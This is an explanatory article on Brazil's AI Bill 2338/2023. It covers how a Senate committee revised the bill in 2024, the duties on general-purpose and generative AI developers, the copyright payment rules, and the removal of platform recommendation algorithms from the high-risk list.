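# Brazil's AI bill in the Senate and Laura Schertel Mendes's assessment of it

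## How a Senate committee rewrote the bill

Bill 2338/2023 would create a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed a much revised version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The bill would apply to both companies and public bodies. It would ban a few uses of AI, allow a longer list of risky uses under extra duties, and give rights to people affected by AI systems. A temporary committee of senators, known by its Portuguese initials as the CTIA, made most of the revisions during 2024. Senator Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur, the member who studies a bill, rules on amendments and proposes the text for the vote.

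### The jurists' draft

Pacheco's bill took most of its content from a commission of jurists that the Senate had set up in February 2022 to draft a replacement for three earlier AI bills. One of the three, Bill 21/2020, had already passed the Chamber and consisted mainly of principles. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The jurists heard more than 50 experts, received over a hundred written contributions and divided the drafting among five working groups. They approved the draft unanimously at a meeting on 1 December 2022, where Mendes presented it. The Senate published a full transcript of the meeting as *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (Senado Federal, 2022).

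Mendes described three pillars. The first was a list of rights that apply whatever the system's risk. People have the right to know in advance that they are dealing with AI, to get an explanation of its decisions, to contest decisions that significantly affect them, and to have a human take part. They also have rights to non-discrimination and personal data protection.

The second pillar graded AI systems by risk. The jurists banned three uses as "excessive risk": subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their health or safety, systems that exploit weaknesses such as age or disability to the same end, and universal social scoring by the state. The bill permitted high-risk systems but subjected them to heavier obligations. The high-risk list included critical infrastructure, school admissions, recruitment, credit assessment, the administration of justice, medical diagnosis, criminal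 investigation and border control. Before putting a system on the market, its supplier had to carry out a preliminary assessment to determine its risk category. Mendes called this simple, since the supplier only had to compare the system with the list.

The third pillar was governance. A few transparency duties would apply to everyone. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would also have to keep documentation and automatic logs, test reliability, manage data to limit bias, and make results explainable. They would be liable for damage even without fault, while for other systems the law would presume fault unless the company disproved it. The executive would name one authority to supervise all this. Mendes said it was needed to receive the impact reports, update the high-risk list and check compliance.

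### From committee to floor

The CTIA could only recommend a text; the full Senate had to vote on it. The rapporteur presents a report to the committee, which here included a substitute text replacing the bill's entire wording. Senators may ask for time to study it and may file amendments. The rapporteur answers these in a supplementary opinion, which can include a revised text. After the committee votes, the bill goes to the Senate floor, where senators can ask for separate votes on particular passages, and then to the Chamber of Deputies. If the deputies change it, it returns to the Senate before it reaches the president. Gomes repeatedly told colleagues in 2024 that the committee's vote was only a first step in this process.

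The Senate created the CTIA on 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, with a 120-day term that was later extended five times. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it, and Marcos Pontes, an astronaut and former science minister, was vice-chair. Pontes and the rapporteur, Gomes, both belonged to former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL), as did several of the bill's most persistent critics, so Gomes was negotiating largely with his own party.

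The committee held twelve formal hearings, according to the supplementary opinion of July 2024. Gomes spoke of more than 140 hearings in April 2024 and Senator Chico Rodrigues of more than 80 that December, but their figures presumably also include seminars, meetings and the jurists' work.

### April to July 2024: three versions and a missed vote

Gomes published a preliminary text on 24 April 2024 and invited comments until 8 May. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), he stressed that it was not yet a formal report. He presented it as a synthesis of the Chamber's bill and Pacheco's. The text added exemptions for research in controlled settings and for open-source software, unless they were high-risk. It also added chapters on promoting innovation and on generative AI, and strengthened protection for artists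 and journalists.

Its main new institution was the SIA, a national system of AI regulation and governance. Gomes called the design hybrid. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own fields: the central bank in finance, the health agency Anvisa in medicine, and Anatel in telecommunications. A coordinating authority would harmonise their work and oversee sectors that had no regulator. The executive wanted the data protection authority, the ANPD, in that role, and Gomes agreed, provided that the government strengthened it first. He thought Brazil could not afford to build a new agency. The jurists had not demanded one either, since they left the choice of authority to the executive. The SIA did, however, move power from one supervisor to many.

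A first formal report followed in early June. In it, Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, kept the architecture of rights and risk tiers but altered several of its parts:

- Everyone affected by an AI system kept the rights to information, privacy, human participation and non-discrimination. The rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review now applied only to high-risk systems and to those with relevant legal effects.
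- The special liability rules disappeared. Gomes left damage to the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code, which he thought had proved adequate.
- The bans grew. They now reached autonomous weapons, systems that predict crime from a person's traits or past, systems that facilitate child sexual abuse material, and live biometric identification in public places, the last with exceptions for certain police work.
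- The preliminary assessment remained compulsory. Developers and the organisations deploying a system had to complete it before use and keep the records for five years, whatever the level of risk.

On 11 June the Senate held a floor debate with fourteen invited speakers. According to Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), they included Marcelo Almeida of the software association Abes, Rony Vainzof, a consultant to the São Paulo trade federation Fecomercio-SP, and Rafael Zanatta of the research group Data Privacy Brasil. Viana told them that the committee had already taken in more than a hundred suggestions and could still take in more. Miguel Matos, president of Congress's advisory council on the media, supported passage and praised the risk tiers for focusing effort on the systems that needed watching. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, of the council that oversees the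 courts, described AI tools already sorting cases in Brazilian courts and said nobody wanted a robot as a judge.

Gomes presented the report to the committee on 18 June. By then he had ruled on dozens of amendments, up from six at the start of the month. The committee gave all its members time to study the report, which delayed the vote for the first time. Pontes asked for more hearings and got three, on 1, 2 and 3 July.

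The supplementary opinion of 4 July, reproduced in Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), listed fifteen changes, many of them corrections of numbering and wording. Among the substantive changes, Gomes revised the risk categories so that no whole economic sector would count as high-risk, and required regulators to weigh how likely and how serious a harm was. He added trade secrets to the foundations of the law and gave more room to self-regulation and international certification. He also completed the removal of credit assessment from the high-risk list. A month earlier he had refused to remove it because it "undeniably" had relevant consequences for people.

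Gomes rejected most of the new amendments, though. Senators had asked him to cut back the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and of the measures taken to limit harm. They objected to public participation in the assessment, its publication and the hiring of outside consultants. Gomes answered that risk-based regulation needed some public scrutiny.

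Viana set the committee's vote for the following Tuesday, 9 July, and hoped for a floor vote in the week of the 15th, but neither took place.

### What the delay to November brought

The next reading of a text came on 28 November. No senator explained at that meeting why the July vote had not taken place, but Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records two relevant circumstances. Marcos Rogério, a PL senator from Rondônia, had filed formal requests to postpone both the discussion and the vote, which Viana now declared moot. Viana also mentioned "four, almost five months" of leave and absence, apparently his own, because Gomes welcomed him back. Viana had been running for mayor of Belo Horizonte.

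Gomes now accepted, in whole or in part, at least seven of the critics' amendments that he had rejected in July. Four, from Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, removed the requirement that each company have an "encarregado", an internal person or committee to supervise its use of AI and deal with the public and the authorities. One from Izalci Lucas removed large scale as a criterion for high risk. Gomes reasoned that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion could have created a heavy regulatory burden. Two more widened the exemptions for private, non-economic use and for research and development before a product reaches the market, though the bill still covered testing in real conditions.

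In the largest concession, Gomes accepted part of an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli and changed the preliminary assessment from a duty to a good practice, with incentives for companies that carried it out voluntarily. He argued that this would encourage companies to manage risk actively instead of merely complying. That may happen in firms that already take risk management seriously. But the assessment had also required companies to decide, and record, whether their systems were high-risk. The heavier duties still applied after the change, but a company that skipped the assessment would leave no document for a regulator to examine.

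Gomes also confirmed the ANPD as coordinator of the SIA and again ruled out a centralised agency, which he thought could add bureaucracy without protecting rights. An amendment by Viana added incentives to attract data centres.

### Two more days in December

The committee was now due to vote on Tuesday, 3 December. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 23ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) records that the chair and rapporteur agreed to let senators file amendments until the day before. The number of amendments rose from 149 to 198, and on 3 December Gomes submitted another supplementary opinion. The bill did not go on that day's agenda, and the committee met on Thursday, 5 December instead.

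Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) does not make clear who requested those 48 hours. Senator Rodrigo Cunha said only that it had been "the necessary time". Viana told the meeting that he had spoken to the senators one by one, and Marcos Rogério thanked him for not being inflexible about timing. The new text is dated 3 December, so its concessions were mainly a response to amendments from the preceding days. The extra time seems instead to have led to an understanding that both sides would let the text through the committee and leave their disagreements for the floor. Senators from the governing Workers' Party (PT) and the PL described such an understanding. Marcos Rogério did not press his objection to putting copyright rules in an AI law, and government senators announced that they would reopen amendments of his that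 Gomes had accepted.

The best-known change in this version removed online platforms' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. The version also let the coordinating authority act directly only in activities that had no sector regulator, and it required any authority adding a use to the high-risk list to give fuller reasons. Gomes inserted a clause requiring the SIA to study periodically whether the law needed updating.

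He also gave way on algorithmic impact assessment. He credited ten amendments with removing "excessive requirements" but did not specify the requirements. He had rejected at least five of these amendments in July, citing public scrutiny. He presented the list as a correction, covering amendments he had accepted but left out of his earlier opinions, so some of the loosening may date from November. He now said he had relaxed the rules on both kinds of assessment "considerably" out of respect for economic freedom.

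The committee approved the report on 5 December by symbolic vote, which doesn't record how each member voted, and asked for urgent treatment on the floor. A count of four substitute texts fits the formal record: the report of 18 June and the supplementary opinions of 4 July, 28 November and 3 December. Gomes had claimed "a preliminary text and four reports" a week before the vote, when the last of these did not yet exist. He probably counted the early June report separately.

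### Who asked for what

Gomes acknowledged much of the lobbying in his own speeches. The Senado Federal's minutes show that in April he thanked associations of health insurers, pharmacies, banks, fintech companies, retailers and software firms for persuading him to rely on existing regulators. These groups therefore helped shape the SIA's sector-based design. Gomes also defended the design on its merits, arguing that nobody was better placed than the central bank to regulate AI in finance.

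The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) wanted the law to do more for development. Gomes credited the CNI and the digital rights network Coalizão Direitos na Rede with convincing him to write the chapter on innovation. On 4 July he brought up the CNI again, said that an agreement was necessary, and echoed its concern about development by complaining that Brazilian factories were turning into assemblers of foreign parts. In the same speech he criticized people who reopened points after closing a deal on them, calling this stalling and "boycott" rather than negotiation. He named nobody, so it is unclear whether he meant the CNI.

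Technology companies appear mostly through their associations. Gomes's lists of contributors include Brasscom, Conselho Digital and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade body, but neither Google nor Meta. The lists show who sent material or took part, but not what each one wanted. The only evidence of pressure is what the senators said. Viana complained in July of last-minute objections and of press stories that did not match the committee's work, and warned that no single sector would direct the report. Gomes had to deny that the bill was a way of passing a law on fake news or of rewriting the electoral code. These statements make an organised campaign plausible but do not show who was behind it.

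The amendments are firmer evidence of what was demanded, though not of who drafted the amendments. Opposition senators and their allies pressed for lighter assessments, a narrower high-risk category and wider exemptions, and by December they had won a good part of each. But Gomes kept the high-risk list open so that regulators could add new uses, arguing that a closed list would favour companies whose risky products were not on it. He also rejected a tax-free zone for data centres and a proposal to seat employers' confederations in the SIA, which he described as a body for coordinating public authorities.

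Labour gained less from the revisions. Senator Paulo Paim of the PT had proposed, in an amendment to one of the older bills, that anyone wanting to use AI in public or consumer services first study its effect on jobs and prove that it would benefit society. In June, Gomes added a section on protecting workers that he said incorporated the logic of Paim's proposal. In July, he assigned a body within the new system to work with the labour ministry to assess AI's effects on the workforce. A guideline on training followed in November, after Rogério Carvalho, another PT senator, raised the subject that week.

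By 5 December Gomes was describing the whole section as minimum guarantees that "only" guided public policy and left the executive to develop the debate. Humberto Costa, also of the PT, had wanted a right to human review of algorithmic decisions about workers. He gave the example of app workers who are removed without knowing why, and told the committee that the text did not fully meet the demand. Guidelines for the state are much weaker than what Paim and Costa had asked for, which would have bound whoever used the system.

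Before the vote that day, Gomes thanked the organisations that had supported his work and the text, including the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the CNI. He said the CNI had "indicated convergence" with the text and with recommendations. Gomes, the rapporteur, gave this account of the confederation's position minutes before he needed the votes, but no senator at the meeting disputed it.

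## Rules for general-purpose AI and payment for copyrighted works

The bill's high-risk list classifies AI systems by use. But the same large language model can screen job applicants, draft contracts or write songs, depending on who builds on it. The bill therefore sets separate duties for developers of such models, in articles 29 to 33, and copyright rules for their training material, in articles 62 to 66.

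Article 4 of the revised bill (National Congress, 2024) defines general-purpose and generative AI. A general-purpose AI system is based on a model trained on large-scale databases, can perform a wide variety of tasks and can be built into other products. Generative AI is a model designed to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Most chatbots fit both definitions, but a program that only composes music is generative and hardly general-purpose.

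### Duties on developers

The full wording of these duties is in the substitute text of 3 December 2024, which Gomes presented to the committee in *Complementação de Voto*. Two days later the committee deleted article 31, on risks from generative AI, and the full Senate then reworded only article 44. Articles 29 and 30 therefore passed as Gomes had written them, apart from any editorial revision.

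Article 29 applies to every developer of a general-purpose or generative system, whatever the risk. The developer must carry out a preliminary assessment of the system's expected level of risk, including any systemic risk. This assessment is voluntary for other systems but remains compulsory for these developers. It must consider all reasonably expected uses, not only those the developer advertises.

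Article 32 of the same text covers developers who let other firms build on their models, for instance through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). These developers must cooperate with the firms for as long as they provide the service, so that the firms can limit risks and respect the rights in the bill. Gomes added that developers owe this cooperation only "to the extent of their participation".

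Article 30 applies only where there is systemic risk, meaning possible harm with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Before releasing such a system commercially, the developer must:

- describe the model and document the tests used to identify and manage foreseeable risks;
- document the risks that it could not mitigate;
- use only data gathered and processed lawfully, in line with the data protection law and the bill's own chapter X, which contains the copyright rules;
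- publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to reduce waste and the use of energy and other resources;
- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the firms that build on, distribute or use the system.

Most of these duties are documentation requirements. A developer must record the risks that remain, but article 30 does not set a level of remaining risk that would bar a release. The rule on data is stronger because developers must comply with the copyright rules before they can put the most consequential models on the market.

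The developer first assesses whether its model poses systemic risk. The definition contains no threshold for computing power, users or revenue, so developers of similar models could reach different conclusions. Under article 12, the ANPD, working with the sector regulators, may reclassify a system after giving notice and a chance to respond, and may order an algorithmic impact assessment. The wording of this power doesn't mention systemic risk but is probably broad enough to cover it. Article 33 also lets the ANPD, in collaboration with the rest of the SIA, simplify or waive the duties in this part of the bill.

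A firm that builds on someone else's model is clearly entitled to technical documentation only if the model carries systemic risk. Otherwise it must rely on the duty of cooperation and on its right to request information for its own risk assessments, within the limits of trade secrecy. This difference could matter a good deal because article 18 treats a firm that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, as a developer. Three amendments would have removed the change of purpose from that rule. Gomes rejected them, arguing that a new purpose can by itself alter the risk.

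Article 30 also covers free and open-source models. But article 1 requires the SIA to create simplified regimes for open formats that are not high-risk, so their developers may have lighter duties once regulations exist.

### The amendments to article 30

The duties based on systemic risk were added late in the committee's work. DataGuidance (2024) listed them among the new features of a version that preceded the 5 December vote. Senator Alessandro Vieira's amendment 14 extended article 30 to cover generative AI as well as general-purpose systems. Gomes also accepted parts of two more Vieira amendments, which led to the duty to write documentation for other firms and a definition of "API".

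Gomes included all three in his December list of overlooked amendments. The official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), is consistent with his account of number 14, which is missing from the accepted lists of July and November and first appears on 3 December.

The extension left ambiguous wording in Articles 29 and 30, which refer to systems that are "general-purpose and generative". A lawyer could read this as requiring both, but Gomes said the amendment brought in generative systems "also", which suggests that being generative is enough. On his reading, a music generator with systemic risk would be covered even if it could do nothing else.

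By contrast, four amendments, two from Mecias de Jesus and one each from Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira, sought to confine the duties on general-purpose and generative AI to systems classed as high-risk. Gomes rejected them, saying that the text already applied to systems with systemic risk. That is true of article 30 but not of article 29, which covers everyone. The amendments would also have changed who bears the duties. High risk depends on use, so the developer of a model with no fixed use could have argued that the duties belonged to whoever later used it in a high-risk way.

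### Labels on synthetic content

Article 19 requires synthetic content to carry an identifier that lets people verify its authenticity, origin, modifications or transmission. The bill defines synthetic content as images, video, audio or text that an AI system has generated or significantly modified. The requirement takes account of the state of the art and the context of use, and regulations will set the details.

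An identifier could be a visible label or data embedded in a file, which a viewer would see only with the right software. The ANPD has to provide a library of software to help with compliance, ideally following a widely recognised international standard. The rule is looser for artistic, cultural and entertainment works, whose makers may disclose synthetic content in the credits or metadata if there is no risk of spreading false information. Article 20 also gives the state, companies, researchers and civil society the general task of developing ways to detect and label synthetic content.

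### The copyright chapter, step by step

The copyright rules are formally one section of a chapter on innovation, though most people call them the copyright chapter. In *Indicação 76/2026*, Silvia Gandelman, who chairs the copyright commission of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, reproduced the rules as the Senate passed them and warned that deputies might delete them (Gandelman, 2026).

Article 62 requires developers that use protected content to publish a summary of that content on an easily accessible website. Trade secrets limit what the summary must reveal, and a specific regulation will set its form. The duty applies regardless of systemic risk.

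Article 63 makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to extract patterns. It allows scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries to mine protected works for AI research and development. The institution must have lawful access and no commercial purpose, use no more than it needs, and neither harm the rights holders' economic interests nor compete with the normal exploitation of the works. It must store copies securely, keep them only as long as necessary and never display or distribute the works.

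An institution that a for-profit AI supplier controls, or is linked to, cannot use the exception, so a company cannot route its training through an affiliated laboratory. Public and private bodies may mine works to combat copyright infringement, for example to detect piracy. Journalism is not on the list, so a newspaper that wanted to train a tool on other publishers' articles would be in the same position as any other company.

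In all other cases, article 64 lets rights holders prohibit the use of their works in developing AI systems. It does not require them to give a reason, although *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) described this as a right to oppose uses that contradict the creator's interests. The article also doesn't set out a procedure, so a songwriter might have to write to each developer, or a notice on a website might be enough. If a rights holder refuses after training, the company may still owe damages for its earlier use of the work.

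Article 65 requires any "AI agent" that uses protected content in mining, training or development to pay the rights holders. The term covers developers, distributors and organisations that deploy a system. The article as passed does not make payment conditional on commercial availability or purpose, although Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* reported that payment would depend on the system being commercially available, and the law firm BMA also tied it to a commercial purpose.

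Rights holders may negotiate directly or through the collecting societies that the Copyright Law regulates, and may license their work for free. The payment calculation must be reasonable and proportionate, and take into account factors such as the size of the AI agent and how far the system's output competes with the originals. The parties negotiate freely, within the Civil Code's rules on good faith and unfair bargains.

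Foreigners living outside Brazil can claim payment only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. Otherwise, the article forbids charging on their behalf.

**Image and voice.** Article 66 requires AI systems to respect personality rights when they use images, audio, voices or video that identify real people.

### A company trains on Brazilian songs

Suppose a company in São Paulo trains a commercial song generator on Brazilian recordings, including a samba that a composer in Salvador wrote and a singer in Recife recorded for a label in Rio.

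The company has a commercial purpose, so the research exception does not apply to it. Its system is generative, so it must do the preliminary assessment. It must also publish a summary of the protected works it used, but future regulation will determine whether the summary has to name the samba or can refer to a catalogue of recordings. If the system carries systemic risk, the company must also summarise the whole training set and meet the other requirements of article 30.

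The AI company would have to pay for both the composition and the recording. The composer, or a publisher that has acquired the rights, holds copyright in the song. The singer holds related rights in the performance, and the label holds them in the recording. All three rights holders live or operate in Brazil, so the reciprocity rule does not affect them. An American label could claim payment only if the United States offered Brazilian labels equivalent protection.

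The criteria suggest that a large company should pay more than a start-up. They also suggest that a music generator whose sambas replace existing ones on playlists should pay more than a tool that identifies chords, because the generator's output competes with the originals.

The bill sets no fee per song, percentage of revenue or minimum payment, and it includes no formula for dividing the money between composer, singer and label. The chapter also does not specify whether the company pays once or each time it retrains, or who sets the price if talks fail. Rights holders who negotiate directly can start without waiting for regulation, which implies that collective payment may have to wait.

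If the composer refuses, the company has to leave the samba out. If it has already trained on the samba, it faces a claim for damages. Under article 50 of the 3 December text, regulators could also fine it up to R$50 million per infraction or up to 2 per cent of its group's gross revenue in Brazil, though the wording leaves unclear how the two limits relate. They could also suspend the system. The songs the system generates would need identifiers, and a song that imitated the Recife singer's recognisable voice would raise a separate question under article 66.

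A foreign competitor might escape many of these rules. The copyright chapter has no rule for training that takes place abroad, or for models trained before the law takes effect. If most of the systems that use Brazilian musicians' songs come from abroad, these gaps would matter more to the musicians than the exact size of the fee.

### The artists' case

Creators had campaigned for such rules since the committee's first drafts. In April 2024 the national bar association, the Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil (2024), joined creative-sector groups in asking senators to add copyright provisions so that artists, academics and journalists would not lose rights.

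At the committee's meeting on 5 December, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues read out the signatories of a letter supporting the report, according to the Senado Federal transcript. They included some of Brazil's most famous artists, among them Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque, Milton Nascimento and Fernanda Torres. Film and television workers organised as the "Responsible AI Front". Zanatta and Rielli reported that they wanted credit for authors, fair pay and a right to oppose uses contrary to their works.

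The singer Monte argued in *Carta ao Congresso brasileiro* that protected works are essential inputs for AI and that no other economic activity gets its inputs for free. Senator Humberto Costa made the same point on 5 December, using the example of iron in metalworking. Rodrigues added that the constitution protects authors' rights and that earlier internet laws had neglected them.

The comparison with iron is limited because training on a song doesn't use it up. The artists have a better argument about competition, since a company can train a generator on a songwriter's catalogue and then sell cheap substitutes for it. Article 65 accounts for this by making competitive effects part of the price. The chapter gives artists payment and a right to refuse, but it doesn't require generated songs to credit the works behind them, as artists had wanted.

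### The case against the chapter

Opposition to the chapter in the Senate came mainly through senators' amendments. Marcos Rogério's amendment 151 would have removed copyright from the bill, on the grounds that the subject was complex enough to need its own detailed analysis and did not belong in a general law on AI. Zanatta and Rielli wrote that Gomes rejected the amendment, but the Senado Federal file lists it as accepted in part, along with six other copyright amendments, and lists one by Efraim Filho as accepted in full. The chapter stayed in the bill, so Rogério's main demand was not met. Gomes said only that the changes balanced the interests of the sectors affected.

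Amendment 161, by Senator Mecias de Jesus, would have opened the mining exception to AI developers generally, subject to conditions such as lawful access, and removed the duty to pay. Gomes rejected it. The argument for such an exception is that a model learns statistical patterns from works and is not built to republish them, much as a musician may learn from records without paying for every influence. The analogy is weaker when a system can produce thousands of competing songs a day, but it explains why developers might see a training fee as a charge for learning.

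Izalci Lucas, who filed two of the partly accepted amendments, told the committee that his main concern was to avoid restrictions on technological innovation and that Brazil risked depending on what happened abroad. His concern has some basis in the chapter. A Brazilian start-up would have to find and negotiate with thousands of rights holders, while a foreign company might train its models where the law does not apply. The reciprocity rule could also make Brazilian works more expensive to use than many foreign ones. Developers might then use fewer Brazilian works, which would leave Brazilian users with models that contain less information about Brazil.

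Whether the chapter eases or adds to AI companies' obligations depends on what current law requires. At a September 2025 hearing, in slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the culture ministry's copyright secretary argued that dropping the chapter would burden companies and users, because existing law requires prior authorisation. On that view, the chapter is partly a concession to industry, because it replaces a duty to ask first with a right to refuse and a duty to pay. BMA noted that payment without prior authorisation follows a different logic from existing copyright law. If training needs no permission today, the chapter creates a new cost. Other slides from the hearing defended the right to refuse as the basis for a licensing market, since companies have little reason to buy licences for works that rightsholders cannot withhold.

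EGEDA Brasil, a collecting society for audiovisual producers, also wanted changes to the Senate text. It sent the Chamber proposals drafted by the copyright specialist Luca Schirru.

### Provisions that do not fit together

A 2025 study in the copyright journal IIC found that scope and definitions are inconsistent across the bill's provisions, and the bill's text supports this finding.

All AI agents have a duty to pay, but only developers have a duty to disclose. A broadcaster that buys a system and tunes it on songs would owe payment, but would have to disclose the songs only if regulators counted it as a developer. The bill also uses "development" inconsistently. Article 62 defines it, for the whole chapter, to include mining, training and even the application of a system, but Article 65 lists "mining, training or development" as separate things. Read literally, the Article 62 definition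 would let a songwriter object when someone runs a finished system on a song, for instance to transcribe the lyrics.

The research exception has a similar gap. Zanatta and Rielli wrote that the rules on information, opposition and remuneration do not apply to research bodies that meet the exception's conditions. That was probably the intention, but only article 64, on refusal, refers back to the exception. A university that releases a free model still counts as a developer under article 4, and article 62 does not exempt it from publishing a summary.

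The labelling rule applies to any AI system that generates synthetic content, but the 3 December text placed the rule in a section on high-risk systems. A company whose image generator was not high-risk could therefore argue that the rule did not apply.

The most serious mismatch is between the copyright chapter and article 1's exemption for research and development, because training happens before a system reaches the market. The song company could argue that it owed no disclosure or payment until release, and a company that trained a model but never released it might owe nothing under the chapter. Article 1 keeps the existing Copyright Law in force during research and development, so the composer in Salvador could still sue, but the court would have to decide whether training without permission already breaks that law.

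## Recommendation algorithms leave the high-risk list and the Senate votes

Until December 2024, item XIII of article 14 included AI in internet applications on the bill's high-risk list. The news outlet Núcleo, in a report carried by the Pulitzer Center, described the item as covering the "curation, diffusion, recommendation, and automated distribution of content". Platforms use software to select posts, rank them for each user and show some of them to a wider audience, all without an editor. Núcleo gave the algorithms of YouTube, Google, X, TikTok and Meta as examples.

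### How the entry came out

Senators had argued over the entry since at least July, when Marcos Rogério filed an amendment on it. Gomes left it in place then and again in November. At the start of December he received three more amendments, 153 from Marcos Rogério, 165 from Mecias de Jesus and 183 from Izalci Lucas, and used them to delete the entry. Núcleo credited the deletion to Marcos Rogério alone, but Gomes later corrected the record to show that he had accepted 165 and 183 in full and 153 only in part.

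Gomes rejected two amendments that would have kept or altered the entry, number 177 from Mecias de Jesus and number 179 from Humberto Costa. Mecias had therefore asked for both deletion and a lesser change, presumably as a fallback. Gomes also rejected number 189, from Rogério Carvalho. According to the Senado Federal transcript of 5 December, it would have added to the high-risk list the large-scale distribution, prioritisation, amplification or alteration of content by platforms that minors can use or that affect minors' rights.

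Three further changes made it harder to bring the subject back by another route:

- Article 15 sets the criteria that regulators use to name new high-risk systems. Gomes removed from it the risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism.
- He deleted article 31, which had linked generative AI to information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information.
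- He added article 77, on free expression, from another of Marcos Rogério's amendments, number 157.

The text of 3 December already left out the high-risk entry. The Senado Federal file on the bill shows that Gomes accepted amendment 157 only on 5 December, and article 31 was removed the same day. These later changes may explain why the committee's vote was postponed by two days. Viana told the Senate on 10 December that there had been a "great clash" over rules for social networks, and that he had suspended the session so that Gomes could remove the disputed points. He did not say when he suspended it, but 3 December seems the most likely date.

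The bill still lists information integrity among the law's foundations in article 2, defines it in article 4 and mentions it in the rule on reporting serious security incidents. Marcos Rogério had removed the provisions that gave the idea most of its practical effect. He told the committee that he had worked to keep this "core" out of the text, and he read out the definition, which was still in the bill, as an example of the danger.

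### Was the entry too generic?

One of Gomes's two reasons for the deletion was that the entry was "excessively generic" and its technical imprecision could have unwanted effects on important sectors.

The case for removing recommendation algorithms has some merit. Most entries on the high-risk list name a use with obvious consequences for people, such as recruitment or school admissions. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) notes that even facial recognition can be low-risk when it unlocks a phone. The platform entry, as Núcleo described it, named a function that thousands of services perform. A newspaper's "read next" box and a shop's product suggestions also recommend content automatically, and few people would put them in the same category as a border-control system.

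The entry's imprecision could explain why Gomes would rewrite it, but not why he rejected a narrower version. Carvalho's amendment 189 was limited to large-scale distribution and to minors. Gomes turned it down because, he said, article 13 already protected minors. He meant the ban on systems that facilitate child sexual abuse material, which does not cover a feed that shows a teenager hundreds of videos about self-harm.

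### The dispute over free expression

Gomes's second reason was that the entry could affect freedom of expression, which he called a basic premise of any democratic society. Marcos Rogério expanded on this argument, asking who would have the power to decide what information was reliable, precise or consistent, and warning of a "ministry of truth" in the executive. He also objected to a case then before the Supreme Court on Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, because he thought only elected representatives should settle such questions.

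Government senators disagreed. Costa called the conflict artificial, saying the text dealt with people who build AI systems, not those who spread false news. He said anyone who asks a system for an article should get accurate information. Randolfe Rodrigues, also of the PT, wanted the principle as a defence against deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings of real people. Senator Zenaide Maia said someone had used AI to imitate her face and voice in a request to mayors, some of whom had believed it.

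The wording supports Marcos Rogério on articles 15 and 31 more than on the high-risk entry itself. A high-risk classification requires a platform to study, document and reduce the risks of its system, but not to remove anything. A cautious company might respond by showing fewer controversial posts, but that effect is indirect. Article 15 was more open to abuse because it would have let a regulator extend the high-risk category by judging what endangered the integrity of information, which governments and their opponents often disagree about.

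The senators who wanted the deletion from article 15 were the ones most worried about censorship, but the deleted criterion also covered risks *to* freedom of expression. If a moderation system wrongly removed thousands of lawful political posts, regulators could no longer use that harm as a specific ground for calling the system high-risk.

Reporters have attributed the changes partly to lobbying. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* cited pressure from big technology companies and opposition members of Congress. Núcleo, in a report carried by 1619 Education, wrote that several people involved in the deliberations said technology companies and their allies were fighting the restrictions. Some of its sources called Marcos Rogério a spokesperson for big tech on the committee. These sources were anonymous, and Rogério's stated reasons are consistent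 with what he and his party argue about social networks generally. Still, their account fits the outcome, because the deletion clearly benefited large platforms.

### A short-video feed before and after

Suppose a 14-year-old in Belém watches a few videos about extreme diets on a short-video app. The app's software records how long she watches each one, infers that she is interested, and fills her feed with similar videos.

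Under the November text, the feed would have been a high-risk system. The company would have had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, presumably covering the feed's effects on children. It would also have had to keep documentation, test the system and take measures against bias. The girl, or her parents on her behalf, could have asked for an explanation of why she was seeing these videos, contested the result and sought human review.

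Under the text the Senate passed, running the feed no longer triggers those duties and stronger rights. The girl keeps the rights that apply at every level of risk: to know that she is dealing with an AI system, to privacy and data protection, and not to suffer unlawful discrimination. The principles of human oversight, due diligence and auditability also cover all systems. Gomes rejected a late amendment that would have limited them to high-risk systems. But the principle of auditability does not require the company to commission an audit, and it gives the girl no procedure to use.

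Since preliminary assessment was now voluntary for most systems, the company did not even have to record why it thought the feed was low-risk. *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), by the digital rights network Coalizão Direitos na Rede, argued for making the assessment compulsory again. It answered the usual objection about innovation by noting that article 1 already exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and it accepted that smaller companies might have a simpler assessment. However, a compulsory assessment would not restore the high-risk duties for the feed.

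### Could regulators put feeds back on the list?

At first sight, regulators could still add recommendation algorithms to the high-risk list, since Gomes had kept it open to additions if they gave fuller reasons. The criterion about democracy and information had been deleted, but a regulator could still try to justify the addition by the harm that feeds do to children. Gomes suggested something like this on 10 December, when he rejected two amendments on risks to minors partly because articles 14 to 16 already dealt with classification.

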